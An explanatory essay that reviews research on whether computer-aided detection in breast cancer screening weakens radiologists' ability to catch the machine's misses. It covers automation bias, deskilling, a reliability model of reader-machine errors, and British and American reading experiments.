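# Does AI assistance erode the expertise humans need to oversee it?

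## Breast screening, computer prompts, and what losing expertise would mean

Human oversight of AI means that people watch what an AI system does and step in when it goes wrong. The European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. The most familiar form is error detection, in which a person checks the system's output and overrides it if it isn't good enough. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, argue that error detection depends on how detectable the errors are, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether the overseer can do anything effective about them.

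Working with a machine may weaken people's skill at identifying errors. This is hard to test in most occupations because nobody keeps a reliable record of the right answers. Breast cancer screening is an exception, because the professionals who examine the X-rays have worked with computer prompts since the late 1990s, and biopsies and later diagnoses eventually reveal many of their mistakes.

### Reading a mammogram

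A mammogram is an X-ray examination of the breasts. It normally consists of two images of each breast, one from above and one at an angle from the side. The reader, who examines the images, is a radiologist, a trained radiographer or a breast clinician. Readers look for masses, specks of calcium, distortions in the structure of the tissue and differences between left and right. They also compare the images with earlier mammograms if there are any. The signs vary in size, shape and contrast, and dense tissue can hide them. The reader then decides whether to recall the woman for further tests or tell her that the screen found nothing.

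Very few of these women have cancer. England invites women for screening every three years from the age of 50 up to their 71st birthday. In 2024/25, 2.15 million women were screened and 19,291 cancers were found, or 9.0 per 1,000, according to NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high* (2026). Healthcare Management's *NHS England data reveals record breast screening level* reports that English services recalled 68,664 women in 2023/24 and found 16,677 cancers, so roughly three in four recalled women did not have cancer. National standards in *Breast screening supporting information* put the acceptable recall rate below 9% at a woman's first screen and below 4% at later ones.

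With numbers like these, plain accuracy is a useless measure, because a reader who recalled nobody would be right about 99 women in every 100. Researchers therefore measure sensitivity, the share of cancers that the reader recalls, and specificity, the share of cancer-free women whom the reader does not recall. A reader can nearly always raise one by giving up some of the other.

Sensitivity is the harder of the two to measure, because a missed cancer looks the same as a correct all-clear at the time of the screen. It may come to light later as an interval cancer, meaning one that doctors diagnose after a negative screen and before the next screen is due. Not every interval cancer is a reader's mistake, because some tumours were not yet visible, but experts who look back at the earlier images can often see the cancer.

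One way to reduce missed cancers is to have two people read each mammogram. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* explains that much of Europe does this, with a third reader settling disagreements, while one reader is the norm in the United States. Double reading has a modest benefit. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 screens, in which the first reader recalled 3.0% of women and found 6.2 cancers per 1,000 screens. A second reader, who did not know the first one's decisions, recalled another 612 women, of whom 82 had cancer and 530 did not. This raised the recall rate to 3.6% and the detection rate to 7.0 cancers per 1,000 screens.

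### How rarity changes the reader

People searching for something miss it more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In the laboratory experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues that first drew attention to the effect, misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

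Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, looked for the same thing in a working clinic. Over nine months they added 100 known cases, half of them cancers, to the ordinary workload of 14 radiologists at an urban hospital, slowly enough that cancers still made up only about 1% of what the radiologists saw. Nine months after that phase ended, six of the 14 read all 100 cases in one sitting of about three hours, knowing that it was a study. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic but 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory session, where all six spotted seven of the 15 that had been missed in the clinic. The setting changed along with the prevalence, so prevalence may not explain the whole difference. Evans and colleagues point out that motivation should have helped the radiologists do better in the clinic, where the cases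 seemed to be real patients.

Low prevalence mainly changes the reader's threshold for reporting a cancer. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, searchers wanted considerably more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change. Professionals shifted about as much as novices. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so the pooled estimate of the shift may be too high, but its direction is hardly in doubt. A reader who misses more cancers in routine work than in a test has therefore not necessarily lost any skill, and a test set full of cancers may overstate how well anyone who takes it would do in routine work.

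### From prompts to scores

Computer-aided detection (CAD) reached mammography in 1998, when the US Food and Drug Administration approved a tool for it. The software analyses a digital copy of the mammogram and places marks, called prompts, on areas that may deserve a look. In the typical routine, as Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues describe it in *Computer Aided Detection*, the reader interprets the images as usual, switches on the tool, checks the prompts for anything overlooked, and revises the decision if necessary. The tool does not indicate whether to recall the patient for further tests. One version of the ImageChecker, a widely used product, put a triangle on calcium specks, an asterisk on a mass and a cross where it found both.

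Programmers built these tools on hand-written descriptions of suspicious tissue and set a low threshold for marking it. One evaluation that Alberdi and colleagues cite found that the ImageChecker marked up to 90% of cancers. Another found an average of 2.06 prompts per case. Because very few screened women have cancer, almost all prompts were false alarms.

Developers of current AI systems instead train a neural network on large collections of mammograms with known outcomes, and the network learns which patterns indicate cancer. *Efficacy of Mammographic Artificial Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Detection in Predicting Pathologic Complete Response* compares a late version of the older ImageChecker, which uses three symbols, with the newer Lunit INSIGHT, which was trained on about 170,000 mammograms and gives each suspicious region a score from 0 to 100%. Another AI product, the subject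 of *Dual-modality CAD for breast cancer screening*, analyses all four images together, including asymmetries between them, and scores findings from 1 to 10 on a green-to-red scale. Such systems now match radiologists at finding cancers and in some studies outperform them.

The change from prompts to scores matters for anyone who has to catch the machine's mistakes. A prompt only marked a spot for the reader to look at, while a score is an assessment of whether that spot is cancer. A low score for the whole examination is effectively an assessment that the woman is healthy.

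Even the older tools gave readers constant practice in dismissing false prompts and almost none in noticing cancers the computer had missed. If a tool left one cancer in ten unmarked, then at England's rate of 9 cancers per 1,000 women, a reader would meet an unmarked cancer about once in 1,100 women. At two prompts per case, the reader would dismiss more than 2,000 false marks in between.

### Bainbridge's irony

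Bainbridge (1983) gave the first clear statement of the general problem in *Ironies of Automation*, which considered industrial control rooms where a computer runs the process and a human operator stands by. The designers install the computer because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to make sure it is doing the job properly. Bainbridge asked on what basis humans can judge which decisions to accept if their judgement was not good enough to make those decisions.

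She had other reasons for pessimism. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Manual skills fade without use, starting with the finer points of timing. Knowledge also becomes harder to recall the less often people need it, and they build it up only by acting and seeing the result. Yet the operator takes over when something unusual has gone wrong, and handling that requires more skill than average.

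Bainbridge also saw a problem that would take a generation to appear. The first people to supervise automated plants had once run them by hand and were, in her phrase, "riding on their skills", which their successors would not have. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human, might need the most spending on human training.

Bainbridge's argument only partly fits mammography. A plant operator stops controlling the process once the computer takes over, but a reader using an older CAD tool still examines every mammogram and so keeps practising, at least if they follow the intended routine. By her reasoning, skill should fade less with these tools than in a programme where software decides which mammograms a human sees at all. Her point about attention applies to both kinds of screening.

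### Three effects and three tests

Bainbridge's paper covers several kinds of harm, which later discussions often treat as one. It helps to separate three of them, because evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

Automation bias means following a machine's output, or lack of output, when one's own judgement would have been better. The term comes from research on pilots in flight simulators and covers two kinds of error. A mammogram reader makes an error of commission by recalling a healthy woman because of a false prompt, and an error of omission by passing over a cancer because the computer didn't mark it. Alberdi and colleagues describe experiments by Linda Skitka's team in which students monitored a simulated flight with an automated aid. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the other instruments were always right, but many still followed the aid when the instruments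 contradicted it.

To show automation bias, researchers need to compare decisions on the same cases with and without the aid, and look separately at the cases where the aid is wrong. The average effect over all cases can be zero even when the aid improves decisions on some and worsens them on others. A positive result shows only that the aid biases decisions while it is in use, and readers may be as good as ever when the display is off.

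Deskilling is the loss of a skill that someone once had. Testing for it means measuring how well people work without the aid, both before it is introduced and after months of use. Measuring them while they use the aid can hide the loss, since a good aid can compensate for it. A before-and-after comparison is more convincing if it includes a group of similar professionals who went without the aid over the same period, because the workload, the mix of patients and the staff can also change over several months.

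Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because the aid did the work during training. *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (2025) calls much the same thing "upskilling inhibition". A before-and-after comparison can't detect it, because learners who train with an aid may improve every month and still end up well short of where they would have been without it. Researchers need to train one group with the aid and another without it, then test both groups unaided.

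Some writers, including Berzin and Topol in *The Lancet* (2025), add a fourth category called mis-skilling, which means adopting an AI system's errors or biases as one's own. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* notes that this can happen at any stage of a career. The same unaided tests would reveal it as a pattern of mistakes that resembles the AI system's.

### A model of the reader and the machine

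How much this matters for patients depends on how human and machine errors combine. In *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003) treated the reader and the CAD tool as two components of one system, as reliability engineers would.

Strigini and colleagues started from the intended routine, in which the reader and the tool both search the images, and the reader alone judges any suspicious feature that either finds. A feature escapes only if both overlook it. If the two searches failed independently, a reader who overlooks 20% of features and a tool that overlooks 10% would together overlook 2%, the product of the two rates. They abandoned this version because cancers that are hard for the reader may also be hard for the software, in which case both would fail together more often than multiplication predicts. Noticing and judging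 also can't be observed as separate steps, and the prompts may change how the reader searches.

Their replacement assumes much less. It concerns only women who have cancer:

P(Hf) = P(Hf|Ms) × P(Ms) + P(Hf|Mf) × P(Mf)

Hf ("human fails") means that the reader does not recall the woman. Mf ("machine fails") means that the tool does not mark the cancer, even if it marks something else. Ms ("machine succeeds") means that the tool marks the cancer. The vertical bar means "given that", so P(Hf|Mf) is the probability that the reader misses a cancer that the tool also missed.

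Oversight depends on that last quantity. Subtract it from 1 and the result is the catch rate, the share of the machine's misses that the human still gets right:

catch rate = 1 − P(Hf|Mf)

British researchers have since measured it with real readers and real unmarked cancers.

Strigini and colleagues also define an index, t, for how closely the reader's success follows the machine's:

t = P(Hf|Mf) − P(Hf|Ms)

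If t is 0, readers do equally well whether or not the machine has marked the cancer. If t is 1, they are right exactly when the machine is right. Because P(Ms) is 1 − P(Mf), the main equation can take a more convenient form:

P(Hf) = P(Hf|Ms) + P(Mf) × t

Improving the machine alone cannot bring the total below the first term, because readers miss some cancers even when the machine has marked them.

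### Easy and difficult cancers

The paper's worked example has two classes of cancer. Its figures do not describe a real product, but Strigini and colleagues consider their orders of magnitude realistic.

| | Easy cancers | Difficult cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers in the field | 90% | 10% |
| Machine leaves the cancer unmarked | 0.07 | 0.41 |
| Reader misses a marked cancer | 0.14 | 0.40 |
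| Reader misses an unmarked cancer | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| Index t | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Catch rate | 82% | 10% |

The reader's overall miss rate is 0.14 + 0.07 × 0.04, or about 0.143, for easy cancers and 0.40 + 0.41 × 0.50, or 0.605, for difficult ones. The average, weighted 90% for easy cancers and 10% for difficult ones, is 0.189, so the reader and the machine together miss 189 out of 1,000 women with cancer.

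Suppose that engineers can make the machine ten times better, but only on one class of cancer. Improving it on the difficult cancers lowers the overall miss rate from 0.189 to 0.171, or 18 fewer missed cancers per 1,000. Improving it on the easy cancers lowers the rate only to 0.187, or two fewer per 1,000, even though easy cancers are nine-tenths of the total.

The explanation is t, the amount by which a mark lowers a reader's chance of missing a cancer. Among 1,000 cancers, the machine leaves 63 easy ones unmarked, and the improved version marks about 57 of them. But readers were already catching most of these without help, and they miss nearly as many with a mark as without one, so each new mark prevents only 0.04 misses on average. The machine also leaves 41 difficult cancers unmarked. The improved version marks 37 of those, and each new mark prevents half a miss on average. Even a flawless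 machine would leave 166 misses because of the floor, the cancers that readers miss even when they are marked.

Someone who knew only the machine's average failure rate and the average of t would predict 175 misses instead of 189. The prediction is 14 too low because the machine fails most often on the cancers where readers rely on it most. A covariance term in the general equation accounts for this.

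The same figures show that the catch rate can change even when the readers' skill does not. Across both classes, the readers in this example catch 54% of the machine's misses. They catch 20% after the improvement on easy cancers and 78% after the improvement on difficult ones, because the machine then misses a different mix of cancers. A better machine can therefore make its overseers look worse, so a comparison of catch rates is fair only when the cancers are the same or equally hard.

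A high value of the index t may mean that readers follow the machine. It may also occur without any influence between them, if a class of cancers that looks uniform is really a mixture of some that both reader and machine find and others that both miss. P(Hf|Mf) does not show how readers would have done alone, which can be learned only from unaided readings of the same unmarked cancers. If readers miss more of these cancers with the tool than without it, the difference is automation bias.

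### When the reader changes with the machine

All of these calculations assume that readers' behaviour stays the same while the machine improves. Strigini and colleagues warn that this assumption is safe only for small changes. Readers learn about a tool as they use it, and they may become more complacent about its prompts or better at detecting its failures. A more dependable tool may make them less attentive without their realising it. Their behaviour may also change with the proportion of cases that are cancers, which is one reason to be cautious about applying results from a trial with a high proportion of cancers to a clinic.

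In the example, the tenfold improvement on easy cancers brings no benefit if readers start to miss even slightly more of the marked easy cancers, 14.3% instead of 14.0%. The benefit of the improvement on difficult cancers is lost only if readers relax enough for their catch rate on easy cancers to fall much further, from 82% to about 53%.

Strigini and colleagues also give a reason why readers might not change their behaviour when a CAD tool improves. Cancer is rare in screening and the tool seldom fails to mark it, so readers may never see enough misses to notice the improvement. If so, the simple calculation would hold. But because misses are so rare, readers also have very few chances to learn what they look like.

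## British experiments on cancers the computer left unmarked

Strigini and colleagues needed real data to try out their model, and a British trial had just collected some. The UK's Health Technology Assessment (HTA) programme, which commissions research on the costs and effects of health technologies, had paid for a test of the R2 ImageChecker. The trial's researchers hoped to learn whether less qualified readers, especially radiographers, could replace a radiologist as second reader with the help of the tool's prompts.

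### A trial with no average effect

*Impact of computer-aided detection prompts* (Taylor, Champness and colleagues, 2005) describes the trial, which ran at five English screening centres between January 2001 and July 2002. Thirty radiologists, 15 radiographers and five breast clinicians each examined 180 sets of mammograms, 60 of them from women with cancer. Screening had found 40 of these cancers. The other 20 were interval cancers that a panel of radiologists thought the original readers should have caught.

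Each reader read every case twice, once with prompts and once without, at least a week apart. The order varied at random from reader to reader. The films hung on a viewer, and the prompts appeared on a paper printout of the same images. Readers were told to look at the films in the normal way before looking at the prompts, and to decide as if nobody else would read the case.

The prompts made no significant difference to sensitivity or specificity. By the counts in *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2005), readers recalled 75.8% of the cancers with prompts and 75.3% without. They wrongly recalled about 18% of the healthy women either way. In nearly 3,000 unaided decisions about women with cancer, readers failed to recall the woman 741 times, and in 314 of those the tool had marked the cancer correctly. If readers had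 acted on every correct prompt and still caught every cancer they had caught unaided, sensitivity would have risen by 10.5 percentage points instead of half a point.

Taylor and colleagues then tried a set of 120 cases that they had designed to favour the tool. The set included 44 cancers, all of which other readers had previously missed, and the researchers had preferred cancers that the tool marked. Sensitivity among 35 readers rose from 78% to 81% with the tool, just short of statistical significance.

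Alberdi and colleagues compared each reader's two decisions on the same case, one with prompts and one without, and found that the prompts did have an effect. This counts against the obvious explanation that readers had learned to ignore a tool that was usually wrong. Where the tool had marked the cancer correctly, 147 decisions were right only with prompts and 113 only without them. Where the tool had missed the cancer, 73 decisions were right only with prompts and 89 only without them. A contrast this large between the two groups of cancers would arise by chance about three times in 100.

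A clearer effect appeared among healthy women whose mammograms had no prompts. Readers wrongly recalled 15.5% of these women when working unaided and 9.7% when they could see that the tool had found nothing. So readers were paying attention to missing prompts, although the designers had never meant them to count as evidence.

The trial could not show how much this harmed women whose cancers the tool had missed. Readers caught 43% of those cancers without prompts and 41% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The tool missed only about 15 of the 60 cancers, and very few of those had no prompt anywhere on the films.

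### Twenty machine misses

*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) reports a study designed to better estimate how often readers miss a cancer that the CAD software has also missed. The researchers assembled a new set of 60 cases from a collection that the manufacturer had used to train its software. Thirty were cancers, and the software had missed 20 of them. Nine of the 20 were "unmarked", with no prompt anywhere. The other 11 were "wrongly marked", with prompts only where there was no cancer.

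The researchers worried that noticing how much worse the tool had become might change how readers used it, so they made the new set the same size as each of the trial's three sets. It had ten correctly marked cancers, compared with 11 to 13 in the earlier sets, and only five more cancers in total than the earlier set with the most.

Twenty readers who had taken part in the trial read the new set once, with prompts. They recalled 52% of the cancers, compared with 76% in the trial. Sixteen of the 20 recalled the same unmarked cancer, but at most two recalled each of seven others, and two of those seven were recalled by nobody.

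Alberdi and colleagues gave the same films to 19 other readers, without any prompts, to find out whether the computer's failure to mark the cancers had misled the first readers or the cancers were extremely hard to see.

| | Cancers in the set | Recalled with CAD (20 readers) | Recalled without CAD (19 other readers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly marked | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Wrongly marked | 11 | 53% | 66% |
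| Unmarked | 9 | 21% | 46% |
| All cancers | 30 | 52% | 68% |

The differences for all cancers combined, for unmarked cancers and for wrongly marked cancers are statistically significant, but the difference for correctly marked cancers is not. Readers with prompts wrongly recalled 10% of the healthy women and readers without them 14%, a difference that is also not significant.

The catch rate combines the two kinds of machine miss:

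with CAD: (11 × 0.53 + 9 × 0.21) / 20 ≈ 39%

without CAD: (11 × 0.66 + 9 × 0.46) / 20 = 57%

An average reader with prompts thus caught about eight of the machine's 20 misses, and an average reader without them caught about 11.

### Six cancers that may have been invisible

Some of these cancers may not have been visible on the films, and readers can't be blamed for missing those. Alberdi and colleagues asked six of the most experienced readers from the group without prompts to look at the 30 cancers again, knowing where each one was. The six estimated what proportion of readers would recall each woman, and their estimates closely matched the actual proportions. They considered some cancers impossible to see even with a magnifying glass. The researchers set aside six cancers because of these readers' comments, four unmarked and two wrongly marked.

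For the remaining 24, sensitivity was 61% with prompts and 73% without, still a significant difference. Readers with prompts recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers, against 54% for readers without. For wrongly marked cancers, the figures were 55% and 67%. Over the 14 remaining cancers that the computer missed, the catch rate works out at 47% with prompts and 62% without, so the gap shrinks from 18 points to 15.

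Judging from the published percentages, readers without prompts recalled the women with the six discarded cancers nearly half the time, far more often than they recalled healthy women, while readers with prompts recalled them less than a quarter of the time. The cancers may have been slightly visible after all, or something else in the images may have worried the readers. Either way, the reanalysis is a fairly demanding test because it leaves out cases on which the two groups differed considerably.

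Readers sometimes recall a woman with cancer for the wrong reason. In *CAD in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008) used the HTA trial's paper forms, on which readers had drawn what they saw, to study the 45 cancers that at least one reader had failed to recall. In about 13.5% of the recalls of these cancers, the reader had not picked out the cancer as the suspicious feature. This happened 196 times with prompts and 196 times without them, so it does not explain the effects of the prompts. But it does mean that a catch rate based on recalls somewhat overstates how often readers see a cancer that the computer left unmarked.

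### Hard for the machine and hard for people

Strigini and colleagues had suspected that people and software would struggle with the same films, and the HTA trial supports this. Without prompts, readers missed 14% of the cancers that the tool marked and 57% of those it didn't.

The follow-up showed the same pattern. Readers without prompts missed 10% of the cancers the computer had marked and 43% of those it had left unmarked, a gap of 33 percentage points. Readers with prompts missed 19% and 61%, a gap of 42 points. This gap is the index t in Strigini and colleagues' model, and 33 of the 42 points were present even without prompts.

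This overlap also limits how much a second check can help, even without automation bias. If the software and the readers had missed cancers independently, unaided readers in the trial would have caught about 75% of the cancers the software missed, the same rate as for other cancers. They caught 43%. Alberdi and colleagues suggest tuning the software to be more sensitive to the kinds of cancer that readers tend to miss, even if its average performance does not improve.

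### Two ways to miss an unmarked cancer

Alberdi and colleagues offered two explanations in 2004 for how a missing prompt could make an experienced reader overlook a cancer. First, a reader who sees no prompts may cut the search short, pay less attention to the films and never notice a sign they would otherwise have found. Psychologists had proposed much the same explanation for the students in the simulated cockpit. Second, the reader may notice the sign but be unsure about it, and take the missing prompt as reassurance that it is harmless. They would then be using a detection tool to make a diagnosis.

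The evidence for the reinterpretation is more direct. Researchers sat with readers during the trial and in everyday screening, asked them to think aloud, and heard them reinterpret what they saw in light of the prompts. One reader said of a woman with dense breasts that "without the prompt I'd probably let it go", but that having seen the prompt she would probably recall the woman. Others cited the absence of a prompt as a reason not to recall. Over time the readers also formed beliefs about what the tool would and would not mark, and judged its prompts accordingly. Alberdi and colleagues (2005) call the shortened search plausible but say they found no evidence of it in either the trial or the follow-up.

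The routine makes a shortened search less likely. A reader who follows the instructions finishes searching before looking at the prompts, so a missing prompt can affect only the judgement that follows. The search would be cut short only if the reader looked at the printout early or searched less carefully because they expected help, both of which are easy to imagine on a busy day.

The 45 less obvious cancers included 82 separate cancerous features. In their 2008 analysis of the drawings, Alberdi and colleagues found that when a feature had no correct prompt, readers were 4.7 percentage points less likely to mark it with CAD than without, and 3.7 points less likely to rate it as suspicious. When a feature was correctly prompted, they were 1.6 points more likely to mark it and 2.0 points more likely to rate it as suspicious. This is good evidence that readers responded to individual prompts.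 It doesn't separate the two explanations, because a reader who leaves a feature off the form may have overlooked it or seen it and dismissed it. Telling these apart requires a record of where readers look, which later eye-tracking studies provide.

Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, suggest that readers may also miss unprompted cancers because they limit their recalls, rather than because they react to the missing prompt. Readers know that a screening programme can handle only so many recalls. If prompts lead them to recall more women, they may compensate, perhaps without realising it, by demanding stronger evidence for signs that have no prompt. They may then find more cancers overall while missing some they would have caught alone.

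For the same reason, the 2009 paper argues against the word "complacency", which blames the person. Readers can rely on a tool they don't trust, especially when a case is difficult and they have nothing better to go on. They may also do worse because checking many false prompts takes time and attention. Telling them to be more careful would not help much with either problem.

### When relying on a missing prompt makes sense

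Alberdi and colleagues suggest that relying on a missing prompt may be rational. If most mammograms have prompts and most prompts are false, a reader learns little from a prompt. A mammogram without one is less common, and the woman is more likely to be healthy.

A larger British sample makes it possible to check this. *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* (Gilbert, Astley and colleagues, 2008) used a later version of the ImageChecker on about 10,000 mammograms from routine screening in 1996. The tool placed no prompt on 36% of the healthy women's mammograms in a random sample. It missed only five (6%) of the 85 cancers that the original screening had found.

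At those rates, if 90 of 10,000 women have cancer, the computer would give no prompt for about 3,500 healthy women and at most about five women with cancer. A missing prompt therefore lowers the probability of cancer from 9 in 1,000 to about 1.5 in 1,000 or less, so a reader has good reason to take it into account.

The trade-off also looks favourable, at least roughly. Suppose that missing prompts have the same effect in routine screening as they appeared to have in the follow-up, where readers with CAD recalled 21% of unmarked cancers instead of 46% and wrongly recalled 6% of unmarked healthy women instead of 12%. Of five unmarked cancers, readers would then miss about one more than they would without CAD. Gilbert and colleagues' readers, who used CAD, recalled just under 2% of the unmarked healthy women. If they would have recalled twice as many without CAD, the missing prompts spared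 nearly 60 women a false recall. In the double-reading study described earlier, the second reader's extra recalls included between six and seven healthy women for every extra cancer. By that standard, missing one more cancer to avoid nearly 60 false recalls is worthwhile, though the estimate rests on only five recalled women.

But this calculation applies to the average woman without a prompt, while the reader has to judge a particular woman whose films show something doubtful. Two human readers had already found all 85 cancers. Among 49 interval cancers from the same screening round, the tool marked only 16. Many of the others may not have been visible yet, but the pattern fits the British experiments, in which the tool did worst on the cancers that people also found hard. A missing prompt is therefore least informative when the sign is subtle, which is also when an uncertain reader is most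 tempted to use it.

Readers who take a missing prompt as a sign that there is no cancer also need some idea of how often the tool misses one. In each set of the HTA trial, one or two cancers and between six and 11 healthy women had no prompt. In the follow-up set, nine cancers and 18 healthy women had none, so a reader who saw no prompt was looking at a cancer one time in three. Only ten of the 20 readers returned the questionnaire about this. Four of them thought the tool had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found the prompts more useful than in the trial because fewer were distracting. They were relying on the tool about as much as their past experience justified, and did not notice that the follow-up set no longer justified it.

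So the argument holds for the average case but not for oversight. A reader who gives missing prompts their proper weight may make fewer mistakes overall and still catch fewer of the cancers the computer misses. If the reader is there mainly to catch those cancers, the errors matter even if they are rational. Alberdi and colleagues think it may be psychologically impossible to ignore missing prompts altogether, and suggest giving readers a rule for weighing them instead.

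### How much of the gap came from the prompts

The harm is probably smaller than the 18-point difference in catch rates. Alberdi and colleagues decided to test readers without prompts only after seeing the poor results with prompts, so they could not assign readers at random. They describe the two groups as similar in experience and qualifications. But 12 of the 20 readers with prompts were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 without, and the group with fewer radiologists did better.

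The results for correctly marked cancers are another reason for caution. Prompts were most likely to help with these, but the readers without them did nine points better. That could be chance, or the group without prompts could have been more skilled or more willing to recall patients. Greater willingness would fit its higher rate of false recalls. If the groups did differ in either way, perhaps half of the 18-point gap has nothing to do with missing prompts. The procedure also differed slightly, because readers without prompts marked their findings on a diagram of the breasts instead of a printout of the films.

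Other limits concern how well the results apply to a clinic. Half of the women in the set had cancer, compared with about one in 100 in screening, and the tool missed two-thirds of the cancers. The high proportion of cancers is unlikely to explain the difference between the two groups, since both read the same films, but it may have changed how strongly readers reacted to the prompts. The readers with CAD had also learned in the trial that the tool was sensitive, and nobody warned them that this had changed. The experiment is therefore a better model of a tool that suddenly gets worse than of one whose performance is steady. In ordinary practice, British readers can also consult earlier mammograms and a colleague's opinion, which the readers in these experiments could not.

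### The same readers with and without prompts

One American experiment used the same radiologists throughout, so differences between readers can't explain its results. In Zheng (2001), *Soft-copy mammographic readings with different computer-assisted detection cuing environments*, seven radiologists read the same 120 cases under five conditions. One condition had no prompts. In the other four, the tool marked either 90% or 50% of the suspicious features and placed either 0.5 or 2 false prompts per image. The most accurate version improved the radiologists' performance, but performance declined as the prompts became less accurate. With the less accurate versions, radiologists also missed more suspicious features in areas without a prompt.

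Stephen Taplin and colleagues at Group Health Cooperative, a health care system in Seattle, ran a larger experiment with more ordinary cases. Patient Care Online's *For Mammogram's Meaning, Radiologists Reign Over Computer* reports that they drew 341 mammograms from more than 56,000 screening examinations. A third of the women developed cancer within one year, a third developed it in the following year, and a third remained free of cancer for both years. Nineteen radiologists read all the mammograms with and without CAD, in sessions six months apart.

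Overall sensitivity for cancers that appeared within a year barely changed, at 63.2% without CAD and 62% with it. Sensitivity was 82.7% without CAD and 83.1% with it for cancers the tool had marked, but fell from 37.4% to 30.1% for those it had not. The effect of CAD differed significantly between the two groups. As in Britain, the radiologists recalled fewer healthy women when using CAD. Medical Xpress' *Technology can't replace doctors' judgment in reading mammograms* (2006) gives the specificity as 72% without CAD and 75% with it, and quotes Taplin's view that the radiologists may have been deferring to the tool.

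Each row of the table below compares readings of the same cancers.

| Experiment | Readers in the two conditions | Catch rate without CAD | Catch rate with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTA trial | Same | 43% | 41% |
| Alberdi and colleagues, all 20 machine misses | Different | 57% | 39% |
| Alberdi and colleagues, without the six doubtful cancers | Different | 62% | 47% |
| Taplin's experiment | Same | 37% | 30% |

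The catch rate is lower with CAD in every row, but the drop is much smaller when the same people read under both conditions. A drop of seven points is a better guess than 18 for a tool of this generation, and the trial's two-point drop is not statistically distinguishable from zero. These averages also don't show differences between more and less skilled readers.

Gilbert and colleagues conclude that missing prompts did not mislead their readers, who recalled 29 of the 193 women whose cancers had no correct prompt. But those readers never read the same films without CAD, so nobody knows whether they would otherwise have recalled more. They may also have been better prepared than most, because they had spent two months training on practice sets in which the share of cancers gradually fell from 25% to 5%. By contrast, *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) summarises previous studies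 as showing that people miss more cancers when a CAD system fails.

All of this is evidence of automation bias, not of a lasting loss of skill. None of the researchers measured how well readers worked alone before they first used the tool and again after months of using it. The British readers had seen only a training set and a few sets of cases with prompts, which is very little time to lose a skill. On 89 occasions, a trial reader caught a cancer the computer had left unmarked when reading without prompts but missed it when reading with them. The same person made both decisions, usually too close together to have forgotten much in between. Some of these reversals are just the inconsistency of people who read the same films twice, since 73 times a reader caught such a cancer only with prompts.

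## A reanalysis of which readers the computer helped and hindered

The HTA trial's average effect of zero could also hide differences between readers. If 40 readers each found one more cancer with prompts and ten others each found four fewer, the average over all 50 would not change. In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) looked for such a pattern in the trial's data on 50 readers and 60 cancers. They concluded that CAD helped most readers slightly with easy cancers and made the best readers considerably worse at difficult ones.

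### Scoring the cancers and the readers

Povyakalo and colleagues first gave each cancer a difficulty score, d, the share of readers who missed it without prompts. A cancer that ten of the 50 readers missed scores 0.2. The average score across the 60 cancers was 0.24, and 18 scored zero because every unaided reader recalled the woman.

They then gave each reader a score for discriminating ability, s, also from the unaided readings:

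s = sensitivity + specificity − 1

This equals the share of cancers that the reader recalls minus the share of healthy women the reader wrongly recalls. Readers can't raise it simply by recalling more women, since a reader who recalled everyone would score 0. A reader who made no mistakes would score 1. The average reader in the trial recalled about 75% of the cancers and 18% of the healthy women, which gives 0.57. Scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.76.

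Povyakalo and colleagues then used logistic regression to estimate how likely a reader of a given ability is to recall a woman whose cancer has a given difficulty. This method fits a smooth curve to yes-or-no decisions and keeps the estimated probability between 0 and 1. The researchers fitted one model to the decisions made without CAD and another to those made with it.

The researchers used the data to choose the shape of the curves. They started with an empty model and considered adding terms for difficulty, ability, their squares and cubes, and products of the two. They kept a term only if the improvement in fit outweighed a penalty for added complexity. Both final models included products of difficulty and ability, so the gap between stronger and weaker readers could differ between easy and difficult cancers.

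The impact of CAD is the difference between the two fitted probabilities:

impact(d, s) = P(recall with CAD) − P(recall without CAD)

CAD helped most when a reader with an ability of 0.51 assessed a cancer that 28% of readers had missed. It raised that reader's fitted chance of recalling the woman from 0.663 to 0.750. CAD did the most harm when a reader with an ability of 0.76 assessed a cancer that half the readers had missed, lowering the fitted chance of recall from 0.735 to 0.510.

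### Small gains for 44 readers and a large loss for six

Povyakalo and colleagues plotted the impact for every combination of difficulty and ability, then used the plot to divide the readers and the cancers into groups. A line at an ability of 0.65 separated six "highly discriminating" readers from the other 44, and a line at a difficulty of 0.5 separated 15 difficult cancers from 45 easier ones. They then checked the actual decisions to see how sensitivity had changed in the two groups that interested them most.

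| | 45 easier cancers | 15 difficult cancers |
|---|---|---|
| 44 less discriminating readers, sensitivity without CAD | 89.8% | 29.3% |
| Change with CAD | +1.6 points | No figure given |
| 6 most discriminating readers, sensitivity without CAD | 92.2% | 40.4% |
| Change with CAD | No figure given | −14.5 points |

The 95% confidence interval is 0.3 to 2.8 percentage points for the gain and 3.4 to 25.7 percentage points for the loss. Per reader, the gain is about 0.7 cancers (45 × 0.016) and the loss is about 2.2 cancers (15 × 0.145).

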